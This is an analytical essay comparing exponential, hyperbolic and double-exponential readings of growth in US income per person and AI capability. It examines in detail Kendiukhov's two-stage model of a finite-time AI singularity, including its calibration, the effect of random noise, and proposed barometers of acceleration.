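# Exponential and Hyperbolic Readings of Growth in Economic Output and AI Capability

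## Exponential, hyperbolic and other growth curves

Economic output and the abilities of AI systems have both grown fast in recent decades, and the same data can be read in more than one way. On the exponential reading, output or ability grows by roughly the same percentage each year. US income per person seems to fit this pattern. In *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita*, Lera and Sornette (2016) measured average growth of about 2% a year since 1950. On the hyperbolic reading, each doubling takes less time than the last, and a few steady decades are too short a period to show the acceleration.

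Growth at a steady percentage rate is exponential. The best-known form of growth at a rising percentage rate is hyperbolic, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which an exponential never does. Both curves can describe different periods of the same history. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models AI progress as exponential now and hyperbolic later.

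Charts of growth usually have a logarithmic vertical scale, which spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally, so that equal distances up the page stand for equal multiplications. Five curves matter here:

- Linear growth adds the same amount every year. The percentage rate falls as the total rises, so on a log scale the curve climbs and then flattens.
- Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. The doubling time stays the same, and on a log scale the curve is a straight line.
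- Double exponential growth has a percentage rate that itself grows exponentially. On a log scale it bends upward, but it stays finite at every date.
- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises as a power of the level. It also bends upward on a log scale, and it becomes vertical at a finite date.
- An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. On a log scale it starts straight and ends flat.

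Super-exponential growth is the wider term for any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising without limit, whether or not the curve ever becomes vertical. Kendiukhov suggests an upward bend on a log scale as a possible sign of an approaching singularity. This evidence is limited, because a double exponential also bends upward but never becomes vertical.

Some series are recorded as logarithms, and a curve fitted to one implies a faster type of growth in the underlying quantity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from linear to hyperbolic, to four measures of AI capability. One measure was the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A straight line through the logged values means the time horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential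 curve through them means double exponential growth.

Exponential growth does end, but a good fit to early data is very weak evidence of when, because the ceiling of an S-curve hardly affects that data. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has a percentage growth rate of k(1 − A/K), where A is the level, K the ceiling and k the initial rate. When the level is a hundredth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate, and at a tenth of the ceiling it runs at 90%. Anyone who fits a logistic curve at that stage is mostly guessing K. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped model to time-horizon data that others had read as exponential. The S-shape matched the existing points far better than the alternatives within the same model, and it implied a plateau in the near future. The model also assumed that progress flattens without a significant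 breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next AI system released did not follow the forecast.

### The growth equation

One equation produces most of these curves:

dA/dt = kA^n

In the equation dA/dt = kA^n, A is the level of whatever is growing, t is time, k is a constant, and n is the feedback exponent, which sets how strongly the present level drives further growth. Papers use different letters for this exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(n−1). This rate is constant if n = 1, rises with the level if n is above 1, and falls as the level rises if n is below 1. Growth is linear when n = 0.

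Write A0 for the starting level and g for the starting growth rate, as a decimal. The solutions for the two cases that matter most are:

n = 1: A(t) = A0 e^(gt)

n = 2: A(t) = A0 / (1 − gt)

The exponential solution is finite at every date. In the n = 2 solution the denominator shrinks steadily and hits zero at t = 1/g, where A becomes infinite. That date is the finite-time singularity. For any n above 1 the solution is A0 [1 − (n−1)gt]^(−1/(n−1)), and the bracket reaches zero after

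1 / ((n−1)g) years.

Roodman (2020) arrives at the same date in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writing the exponent as 1 + B. An economy growing at 2% a year is 50 years from its singularity with n = 2, 100 years with n = 1.5, and 500 years with n = 1.1. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year is only 10 years away, even with n = 1.1. The formula also holds at every later date, so the remaining time halves each time the growth rate doubles.

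Almost nobody who uses hyperbolic growth equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg compares the singularity in these equations to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limit of a theory's use without making it worthless. Other forces take over before the date when the equation gives an infinite value. The useful question is whether a hyperbola describes some long stretch of the path better than an exponential does.

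Double exponential growth needs a different equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) replaces kA^n with a general function f(A) and calculates how long A takes to reach infinity. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. For f(A) = A^n with n above 1, the integral is finite and there is a singularity. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A follows a double exponential curve, which outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord gives a simple example of how faster-than-exponential growth can be mistaken for hyperbolic growth. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a reader of the economics literature might conclude that the growth was hyperbolic. But if that pattern continued, the measure would grow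 roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite for every t.

Other plots can distinguish hyperbolic growth from similar curves, given enough data. When n = 2, the reciprocal 1/A falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) uses this to identify hyperbolic growth, provided the data are good and cover a wide range. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, straightens a hyperbolic curve of any exponent by also putting the horizontal axis, measured in years left until the singularity, on a log scale. This requires choosing the singularity date before drawing the chart. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that fitting all the parameters at once was "highly degenerate" on short, noisy series, with many different solutions giving the same error to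 within a few percent. They fixed the date by hand instead, and for world population the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 all gave curves that captured the acceleration.

### The implied exponent

A simpler test needs only two levels and two growth rates. The growth rate is kA^(n−1), so if it goes from g1 to g2 while the level goes from A1 to A2, then g2/g1 = (A2/A1)^(n−1). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the implied exponent:

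n = 1 + ln(g2/g1) / ln(A2/A1)

Roodman calls the fraction on the right the "elasticity of growth to level". If a series triples while its growth rate rises from 2% to 3%, the implied exponent is 1 + 0.405/1.099, or about 1.37. If the rate falls from 3% to 2% over the same tripling, the exponent is about 0.63. A constant rate gives an exponent of exactly 1.

The result describes the data but does not prove a mechanism. The formula treats the whole change in the growth rate as an effect of the change in the level, even though something else may have caused it. If a government or company doubles its research spending and growth speeds up, the implied exponent rises above 1 even if the level has no effect on growth. A single step from one steady growth rate to a higher one also gives an exponent above 1 for any window that spans the step, although the exponent is 1 on either side.

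The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale. Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players, are logarithms of an underlying playing strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, as Ord points out, but the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The implied exponent is 0 for Elo and 1 for the odds. Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. But nobody has observed a singularity, and analysts have only a growth rate over a limited range, on a chosen scale. Dollars of output per person have a natural zero and meaningful ratios, while the right scale is much less clear for most measures of AI capability.

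Ord's more general objection is that no measurement over a finite range can establish or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f(A), because the date of the singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part that has not happened yet. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against one, which seems right. He also recommends looking at whether the exponent is changing and at the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the feedback loop takes.

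### How long two curves look alike

The table compares two series that start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year, one exponential and the other hyperbolic with n = 2. It also includes a double exponential whose growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every 25 years. Growth rates, compounded continuously, are in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
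| 0 | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| 10 | 1.22 (2%) | 1.26 (2.6%) | 1.25 (2.5%) |
| 25 | 1.65 (2%) | 2.06 (4%) | 2.00 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.23 (2%) | 4.33 (6.1%) | 5.00 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.66 (2%) | 8.0 (7.8%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.72 (2%) | 8.7 (8%) | infinite |

After ten years the exponential and the hyperbola differ by about 2%, which is smaller than many revisions to historical output figures. After 25 years, halfway to the singularity, the hyperbola has only doubled, and most of its growth comes in the last few years.

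Noise in real series makes the early years even harder to interpret. If each year's growth rate carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average growth rate over T years has a standard error of 2/√T points. After ten years the hyperbolic series has averaged 2.23% a year, against 2% for the exponential. This gap of 0.23 points is well below the standard error of 0.63, so the data barely help to distinguish the two curves. After 25 years the averages are 2.77% and 2%, and the gap of 0.77 points is about twice the standard error of 0.4, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

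Two percentage points of noise is a reasonable order of magnitude for a rich economy. The St. Louis Fed (2003) found that the standard deviation of quarterly US output growth, at an annual rate, had fallen from over 4% to about 2%. Yearly figures should be smoother than quarterly ones, and with only one point of noise the wait would shorten to about 18 years. But good and bad years come in runs, which makes a long average less reliable than the formula implies. Lera and Sornette describe US growth as alternating between periods near 1% and periods near 3%.

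The example also makes the analyst's task easier by assuming that the true starting rate is known. Usually the analyst can only compare an earlier period with a later one. Over the 25 hyperbolic years, growth averages 2.3% in the first half and 3.2% in the second. The difference has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so it is barely more than one standard error, and reaching two takes about 31 years of data. The exponent implied by the two halves is close to the true value of 2, but its standard error is roughly 0.9, so the estimate is also consistent with n = 1.

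Telling the hyperbola from the double exponential is even harder. The hyperbola's exponent stays at 2. The double exponential's implied exponent is 1.96 over the first 25 years, which no realistic data would distinguish from 2, and it drops to 1.48 over the next 25. This is why it is useful in practice to track how the exponent changes, although the two curves have already diverged by the time the change is visible.

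Faster growth shortens all these waits. A series that doubles every year grows as much in one year as a series growing at 2% a year does in about 35, so AI data could in principle distinguish between the curves in a few years, while economic data would take decades. In practice, the AI series are short and the measurements are rough. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted later results well on any single measure, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

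### Why the shape matters

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey models in which AI lowers the growth rate, raises it once and for all, makes it climb without limit, or drives output to infinity in finite time. They consider the last case physically impossible, along with endless exponential growth, but think growth could resemble one of the four cases until land, energy or something else limits it. At a steady 2% growth rate, an economy doubles every 35 years. On the hyperbola in the table, the doubling from 5 to 10 takes five years and the next one takes two and a half.

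AI forecasters face the same choice, and it can change the dates they predict. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do all of a leading developer's coding. It favours a super-exponential trend, on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the time horizon would have to be infinite. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, notes that the one parameter controlling whether time horizons grow super-exponentially could move that model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model does not use time horizons and assumes that capability does not grow super-exponentially. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is still late 2032, because computing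 power and software efficiency grow fast enough to reach that level without super-exponential growth in capability.

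## Kendiukhov's model of a finite-time AI singularity

In Kendiukhov's 2020 model, AI growth becomes hyperbolic once AI matches human intelligence and takes over its own design. Before then, people design AI systems, and because human intelligence stays the same, AI improves at a constant percentage rate. After the takeover, every improvement in AI also makes it better at designing AI.

The model leaves out capital, population and the rest of the economy, so any singularity has to come from the development of intelligence alone. Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. He works with the strong version to avoid arguments about thresholds, since a curve that goes to infinity passes all of them.

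That is true of thresholds on the same scale, but not always of those on other scales. Ord points out that an AI system with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at work whose quality no algorithm can grade. This matters here because the 2020 calibration uses processor performance to measure AI.

The idea of AI speeding up its own development predates Kendiukhov's model. Sandberg describes a 1985 version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which starts when machines reach near-human ability. In Solomonoff's equations, computing power per dollar doubles faster as the community of human and machine computer scientists grows. For three levels of spending, each a tenth of the one before, Sandberg calculates that the model reaches infinity in under five years, about 11 years and over 21 years. Kendiukhov adds the human-led stage that comes first, so he can start from present growth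 rates.

### The two stages

While people are the engineers, the equation is

dA = kIA dt

Here A is the level of AI, I is the intelligence of the engineer and k is a constant. Human intelligence is fixed, so the percentage growth rate kI is fixed too, and A grows exponentially. When A reaches I, which is the point of parity, AI becomes the engineer and A takes the place of I:

dA = kA² dt

The growth rate is now kA, which rises with the level. This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of 2. At parity A equals I, so both equations give the same growth rate and it does not jump at the handover. The singularity comes 1/(kI) after parity, which is 1 divided by the growth rate at parity.

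### The calibration

Kendiukhov sets AI's level in 2019 to 1 and assumes that it doubles every 18 months, as processor performance did. That is growth of 59% a year, or a continuous rate of 46.2%. He estimates human intelligence, I, by comparing computing speeds. Published estimates for the brain range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second. Their median, 10^19, is about 100 times the speed of the Summit supercomputer, which reached about 10^17. So I is 100, and k, the continuous growth rate divided by I, is 0.462/100, or 0.00462.

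The first stage lasts ln(100)/0.462, or just under 10 years, and the second lasts 1/0.462, or 2.16 years, for a total of 12.1 years. Kendiukhov dates the singularity to "around 2030", although counting from the start of 2019 gives early 2031.

The value of I affects only the first stage. Each tenfold increase adds about five years, so even a 100,000-fold error moves the date by less than 25 years. Kendiukhov therefore considers the result robust and concludes that a singularity within decades or centuries is very probable if the assumptions hold. But the brain estimates span more than 11 factors of ten. The highest estimate moves the singularity to 2061. The lowest implies that Summit was already 3,000 times faster than a brain, and extending the trend backwards gives parity in 2001 and a singularity in 2003. Since no singularity occurred in 2003, either the low estimates are wrong or raw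 speed is a poor measure of intelligence.

Kendiukhov calls his date a lower bound and gives four reasons:

- AI's growth rate may rise less than proportionally with the engineer's intelligence.
- The gap between human and artificial intelligence is probably larger than a factor of 100.
- A computer as fast as a brain would not automatically be as intelligent as one.
- Random fluctuations could delay the singularity.

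These are good reasons to expect a later date, but they don't make 2030 a strict lower bound. The growth rate could also rise more than proportionally. With an exponent of 3, for example, the second stage would last only 1.1 years. Kendiukhov also says that hyperbolic growth could begin before parity, either because AI is better at AI development than at other things or because people and AI work well together. His example is chess, where human–machine teams have beaten both people and machines playing alone.

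### How the date depends on the exponent

The general version of the second stage is dA = kA^n dt. Kendiukhov's formula for the length of this stage uses the same k for every n. If k stays at 0.00462 and n is 1.5, the growth rate falls from 46% to 4.6% at the moment AI takes over, and the second stage lasts 43 years. With n = 1.1, the rate falls to 0.7% and the stage lasts almost 1,400 years. The model gives no reason why growth should slow so sharply when AI takes over the engineering.

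The natural fix is to let the engineer's intelligence affect growth in the same way in both stages. This requires recalculating k for each n to keep growth at parity at 46%. The second stage then lasts 1/((n − 1) × 0.462) years, which is 2.2 years for n = 2, 4.3 years for n = 1.5 and 21.6 years for n = 1.1. The table applies the same rule to these and some other growth equations. In every row, AI has a level of 1 in 2019, people have a level of 100, and the first stage is the same.

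| Growth after parity (dA/dt) | Level two years after parity | Length of second stage | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| kA | 252 | no end | never |
| kA^1.1 | 264 | 21.6 years | 2050 |
| kA ln(A) | 278 | no end | never |
| kA (ln A)² | 318 | 10.0 years | 2038 |
| kA^1.5 | 346 | 4.3 years | 2033 |
| kA² | 1,319 | 2.2 years | 2031 |

The exponent therefore affects the timing of the singularity about as much as the size of the gap between people and machines does. Lowering the exponent n from 2 to 1.1 delays the singularity by 19 years, as much as making the gap about 8,000 times larger.

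### The logarithmic case and the integral test

In the equation dA = kA ln(A) dt, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. The solution is the double exponential A = e^(e^(c + kt)), where c is set by the starting level. AI therefore never reaches infinity in finite time. With the calibration above, the growth rate starts at 46% and doubles about every seven years.

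Sandberg quotes one argument for expecting a logarithm, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil argued that the internet's value to each user grows only in proportion to the logarithm of its size, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord offers a similar argument for AI research. If there are A researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of how many others there are, total progress is proportional to A log A. He thinks this is plausible but could easily fail, because duplicated work or a shortage of good ideas could keep progress below A log A.

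To tell whether a given equation dA = F(A) dt reaches infinity, Kendiukhov uses the same test as Ord: the integral of 1/F(A) must be finite. The test is easier to picture as a sum of doubling times:

- If F(A) = kA², the growth rate doubles with every doubling of A. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to 2.
- If F(A) = kA ln(A), each doubling of A adds a constant amount to the growth rate. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and this sum has no limit.
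- If F(A) = kA (ln A)², they shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the sum is finite again.

Kendiukhov's rule of thumb is that the integral is finite if F grows faster than A^(1+s) for some positive s. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the last case, A (ln A)², eventually falls below every such power and still produces a singularity. According to Sandberg, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already found that any power of the logarithm above 1 is enough. Kendiukhov is right, though, that no single function marks the boundary. Ord gives an endless sequence of functions that begins with A log A and A log A log(log A). None produces a singularity, but each does if its last factor is raised to any power above 1.

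The test depends on how F behaves at arbitrarily high levels, so it is little help in predicting the next few years. In the table, A ln(A), which has no singularity, is ahead of A^1.1 two years after parity. It stays ahead for almost 21 years and falls behind only in the last year before the A^1.1 curve becomes infinite.

The integral can be finite even if AI does not design itself. Kendiukhov also considers an economy in which total output, Y, and the level of AI, A, each grow at a rate proportional to the product YA. If either stayed fixed, the other would grow exponentially. When both grow, each raises the other's growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic even if the engineers never become more intelligent. This feedback can run through investment or revenue as well as research.

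*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same integral as a safety condition. If limits on power or computing keep growth slow enough that the integral is infinite, a finite-time singularity is impossible. The condition still allows very fast growth, including double exponential growth.

### Growth with random noise

Real progress is uneven, so Kendiukhov adds a random term to the second stage:

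dA = kA² dt + sA² dW

Here dW is a random shock, independent from one moment to the next, and s is the volatility. He simulated 200 periods with both k and s equal to 0.05. In some runs A exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and in others it never did. Without noise, A reaches infinity after exactly 1/k, or 20, periods. He gives 25, probably because a simulation that moves forward one whole period at a time gives about that figure. With k = 0.01 and s = 0.1, A did not explode within any reasonable time, although without noise it would have done so after 100 periods.

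Kendiukhov concludes that large fluctuations can prevent the singularity. For this equation the result is much stronger: any amount of noise prevents it. To see why, look at the reciprocal, u = 1/A. As A goes to infinity, u goes to zero, so the question is whether u can reach zero. Changing variables with Itô's formula, the standard rule for random processes of this kind, gives

du = (s²/u − k) dt − s dW

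The term −k pushes u steadily down towards zero, which produces the hyperbolic growth in A. The random shocks to u have a constant size. The new term, s²/u, pushes u up, and this push grows without limit as u approaches zero. It is strong enough to keep u from ever reaching zero, so A never becomes infinite.

The upward push arises because a fall in A changes 1/A more than an equal rise does. If A is 10 and then moves to either 15 or 5 with equal probability, its average is still 10, but the average of 1/A rises from 0.1 to 0.133. Since the noise grows with the square of A, this effect becomes overwhelming at high levels of A.

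Kendiukhov derives a closely related equation, but uses it only to show that the process has no well-defined average growth path. Góra's *Population explosion suppressed by noise* uses the same substitution on a nearly identical equation. Mao and colleagues had already proved that any noise, however small, keeps the population in that equation finite.

The two pushes balance at A = k/s², which is also the long-run average of A. This level is 20 in the first set of simulations. In the second it is 1, where A starts, so it is unsurprising that A didn't take off. Over the long run, A is more than ten times its average only about a thousandth of the time. Large explosions are therefore rare under this equation, though Kendiukhov suggests that a large but finite one might matter as much in practice as a true singularity.

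Some of the explosions in the simulations may be artefacts of the time step rather than features of the equation, which Góra warns can happen in such simulations. When A is 20 and s is 0.05, a typical shock over one period is also 20, so a simulation with one-period steps is unreliable. Góra used 65,536 steps per unit of time and still found that the simulated population eventually took impossible values, usually by becoming negative.

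The finding that noise protects against a singularity depends on two modelling choices, so it does not establish that noise would protect the real world from one. The first choice is how to interpret the noise term. In the Itô convention, which gives the equation for u above, each shock is scaled by the value of A just before it arrives. In the Stratonovich convention, common in physics, it is scaled by the value midway through the shock. The s²/u term then disappears, and u becomes an ordinary random walk that drifts down to zero. Sornette and Andersen model stock prices this way in *A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles*. Without the market crashes they add to stop it, their equation reaches infinity with probability 1, at a random date.

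The other choice is the size of the noise. If the growth rate varies by a constant number of percentage points a year, the random term is sA dW. The probability of never reaching the singularity, starting from parity with n = 2, is then e^(−2g/s²), where g is the growth rate at parity. With g = 0.462 and noise of 20 percentage points a year, that probability is less than one in a billion. It becomes substantial, at about 40%, only with noise on the scale of 100 points a year. Ordinary noise would affect when the singularity happens much more than whether it happens.

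### Can noise make exponential growth look hyperbolic?

Kendiukhov also claims, based on the simulations, that noise can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, but that exponential growth cannot be mistaken for hyperbolic. The first claim is right for short series, where random variation easily hides a slow acceleration.

The second half of that claim is wrong. In the earlier example, with 25 years of data and 2 percentage points of noise, growth in about one in eight exponential series speeds up by chance between the first and second halves of the data, by at least as much as the n = 2 hyperbola is expected to. An analyst who saw only such a series would have reason to suspect hyperbolic growth.

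Noise can also imitate more elaborate signs of a singularity. Some researchers look for log-periodic patterns, which are oscillations that speed up as a critical date approaches. *Significance of log-periodic signatures in cumulative noise* notes that Brownian motion, a random walk with no critical date, produces them quite often.

People have also mistaken exponential growth for hyperbolic growth in AI data. A post on the forum LessWrong, *hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits metr*, fitted both kinds of curve to METR's time-horizon data. The simplest hyperbola had a third of the exponential's squared error, and the fits the author thought reasonable put the singularity between November 2025 and November 2026. But the author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw values and the exponential to their logarithms, so the errors were not comparable. When a commenter fitted both to the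 raw values, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for one of the hyperbolas that had seemed better. The author accepted the correction. The mistake here came from the fitting method rather than from noise.

### Consistent with the data, or supported by it

Kendiukhov describes present growth in both the economy and AI as exponential, citing Easterly and Levine and Jones on the economy and Brock and Moore on computing. He says that these trends are "fully consistent with the proposed model". Later in the paper he describes the growth of AI as exponential or double exponential, and gives three ways to read it:

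1. AI is in the first stage, with human engineers.
2. AI is already improving itself, but its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence.
3. AI is already in the hyperbolic stage, and high volatility hides the acceleration.

Kendiukhov says that the model alone is not enough to choose between the readings, but he considers the first most realistic, because AI had not exceeded human intelligence in any general sense and nobody had observed a change in the growth pattern. That was a sensible judgement in 2020, but it requires the trend to be exponential. If AI's growth were double exponential, a first stage with a constant growth rate would not explain it, and the second reading would fit better.

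The third reading looks weakest. With the paper's noise term, A accelerates until it gets near k/s² and then fluctuates around that level, so it does not usually grow exponentially through many doublings. Kendiukhov notes that the volatility of the data could in principle distinguish this reading from the other two.

The larger problem is that data can be consistent with a model, meaning that the model allows them, without supporting it over a rival. They support it over a rival only if they are more likely under the model than under the rival. One rival to the two-stage model has the same first stage but no second stage, so growth stays exponential after parity. The two models make identical predictions before parity, so someone who gave the two-stage model a 10% chance before seeing a century of exponential growth should still give it 10% afterwards.

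The same is true of every row in the table above. The rows share a first stage, but their singularities occur in 2031, 2033, 2038, 2050 or never. Kendiukhov recognises part of this when he notes that, for any assumed I and any observed growth rate, some value of k makes the equation fit. The data determine only the product kI, not how growth would respond if the engineer became more intelligent. On his calibration, parity comes in about 2029, so all the evidence available by late 2026 belongs to the first stage.

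Exponential data do count against some hyperbolic models. If AI had been on a single n = 2 hyperbola and were now growing at 46% a year, its growth rate ten years ago would have been only 8%. A decade of steady 46% growth rules out that path. It supports the claim that strong feedback had not begun, which is true both in the two-stage model and in models where strong feedback never begins.

Later AI data leave similar room for disagreement. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's task results and found that all four matched the existing data equally well, but their forecasts were much further apart. The straight-line trend put the date when AI could complete tasks that take a person 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while the quadratic trend put it between July 2028 and March 2032. METR (2026) says there is little data on exactly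 how super-exponential the future growth of time horizons will be.

The case for a second stage therefore has to come from evidence about whether AI can replace AI engineers, and how much faster progress becomes when it does. Kendiukhov similarly concludes that studying growth curves cannot settle the question without studying AI itself. Ord adds that each turn of the feedback loop takes time, and that a true singularity would require this time to shrink towards zero.

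### The proposed barometer

Kendiukhov suggests building "a kind of a 'barometer'" to track how far growth departs from its exponential trend, so that we can notice when the hyperbolic stage begins.

In the model as written, a barometer would give little warning, because growth is exactly exponential until AI reaches parity with people. The growth rate then doubles in 1.1 years, and the singularity comes 1.1 years after that. Kendiukhov expects a more gradual change, with AI starting to speed up its own development before parity.

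One of Moravec's models, which Sandberg describes, shows what a gradual change might look like. It adds machine effort to human effort instead of replacing one with the other. With Kendiukhov's numbers, the growth rate becomes 46% × (1 + A/I). When AI reaches a tenth of human level, growth is 51% and the singularity is about five years away. Growth is 69% at half of human level, with 2.4 years left, and 92% at parity, with a year and a half left. The singularity comes after 10 years instead of 12, which is another reason not to treat the original date as a lower bound. A rise from 46% to 51% would be hard to see in noisy data, but a rise to 69% should be visible.

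Jafari and colleagues propose a more formal version. They would log benchmark results, computing power and other resources, then estimate the feedback exponent from how the speed of improvement changes with capability. They would also repeat the estimate on two separate sets of benchmarks and check that the results agree.

Their claim that the estimate does not depend on the scale is mistaken, however, as the chess example shows. Even adding a constant to every score changes the exponent, because it changes the percentage increase in the score. Their own capability scale is zero on a chosen reference date, so its logarithm is undefined there. A barometer needs a scale that can be justified independently of the result it produces.

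Even on an agreed scale, a high barometer reading does not necessarily mean that a singularity is coming. With the calibration in the table, the logarithmic equation, which never reaches infinity, has a measured exponent of 1.22 at parity, and this exponent takes almost eight years to fall to 1.1. Throughout that time, the barometer would give a lower reading of 1.1 for the A^1.1 equation, which does reach infinity in finite time.

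## Income per person: the evidence of Jones and of Easterly and Levine

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870 and is the standard example of exponential growth in economics. Economists usually use the US to represent the frontier economy, the country with the most advanced technology. Poorer countries are a less useful guide to how fast technology advances, because they can grow quickly for decades by adopting methods that richer countries already use.

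The economist Charles Jones has studied this trend since the 1990s. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2016) reports that US output per person rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Some departures from the trend were large, but they did not last. Output per person fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its earlier peak.

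Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to US data from 1880 onwards and uses it to predict output per person in 1987. The prediction is too high by only about 5%. If output per person had instead followed a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2 and growth of 1.81% in 1905 (the average rate for 1880–1929), it would have become infinite around 1960.

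### How steady the 2% has been

The table applies the implied-exponent test to average growth rates from Jones's 2016 chapter, treating each as the rate at the middle of its period.

| Periods compared | Earlier growth | Later growth | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 and 1929–2007 | 1.76% | 2.23% | 1.17 |
| 1900–1950 and 1950–2007 | 2.06% | 2.16% | 1.04 |
| 1950–1973 and 1973–2007 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 0.58 |
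| 1973–1995 and 1995–2007 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 1.48 |

The two shorter comparisons point in opposite directions. The two longer comparisons give exponents slightly above 1, which is weak evidence of acceleration. Even if 1.17 were the true exponent, an economy growing at 2% would be almost 300 years from its singularity.

The estimate also depends on the data set. In the older figures Jones used in 1995, growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987, which gives an exponent of 0.96. The different end dates explain little of the gap between the two estimates. Growth from 1987 to 2007 would have had to average 3.6% a year to reconcile the two sets of figures, but it was about 2%. So the apparent acceleration in the first row comes mostly from the change of data.

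Jones's formal tests in 1995 found no significant change in the average US growth rate. Growth was about 0.1 percentage points faster in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. That interval includes a hyperbola with an exponent of 1.4, which would have grown by about 3.4% a year between 1950 and 1987. That curve is much harder to fit to later data, because its growth rate would have reached almost 6% by 2000. With an exponent of 1.17, growth would have been only about 2.6% by then, which noisy data can't easily exclude. The US record therefore counts heavily against strong hyperbolic growth since 1880, but not against a very weak form. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, describes constant growth as "only an approximation".

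Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for, has grown less steadily than income. Economists often use it as a rough measure of technology. In Jones's 2016 accounts, output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, and TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points of that. TFP growth was 3.2% a year until 1973, 0.8% from 1973 to 1990, 2.3% in the late 1990s and 1.1% from 2007 to 2013.

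Comparing 1948–1973 with 1973–2013 gives an implied exponent for TFP of −0.4, and comparing 1973–1995 with 1995–2007 gives 5.8. Neither is a believable estimate of feedback. The level of TFP rose too little over these periods to explain such large changes in its growth rate, so the changes must have had other causes.

TFP is also hard to measure. An article in the International Productivity Monitor (2026) estimates that standard figures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, because official statistics can miss gains early in an investment boom. An error that large would exceed all the measured TFP growth of 2007–2013. Even perfect output figures might not show how fast technology is advancing. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle accelerate enormously while real output growth hardly changed.

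The steady trend also covers a small part of history. In Jones's 2016 chapter, the growth rate for Western Europe and the United States together rises from 0.15% a year in 1500–1820 to 1.24% in 1820–1900 and 1.94% in 1900–2006. The last two rates imply an exponent of 1.29. Jones warns that the stability since 1870 is a misleading guide to earlier centuries.

### Growing research effort and flat growth

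Why has growth been so steady? In an influential group of models from the early 1990s, by Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers. If the workforce grew exponentially and a constant share of it did research, productivity would therefore follow a double exponential.

The data Jones examined in 1995 do not fit this prediction. The number of US scientists and engineers working in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Productivity growth should have risen about fivefold, but it showed no clear trend. Research employment also grew strongly in France, Germany and Japan, but productivity growth fell in France and Japan and showed no clear trend in Germany.

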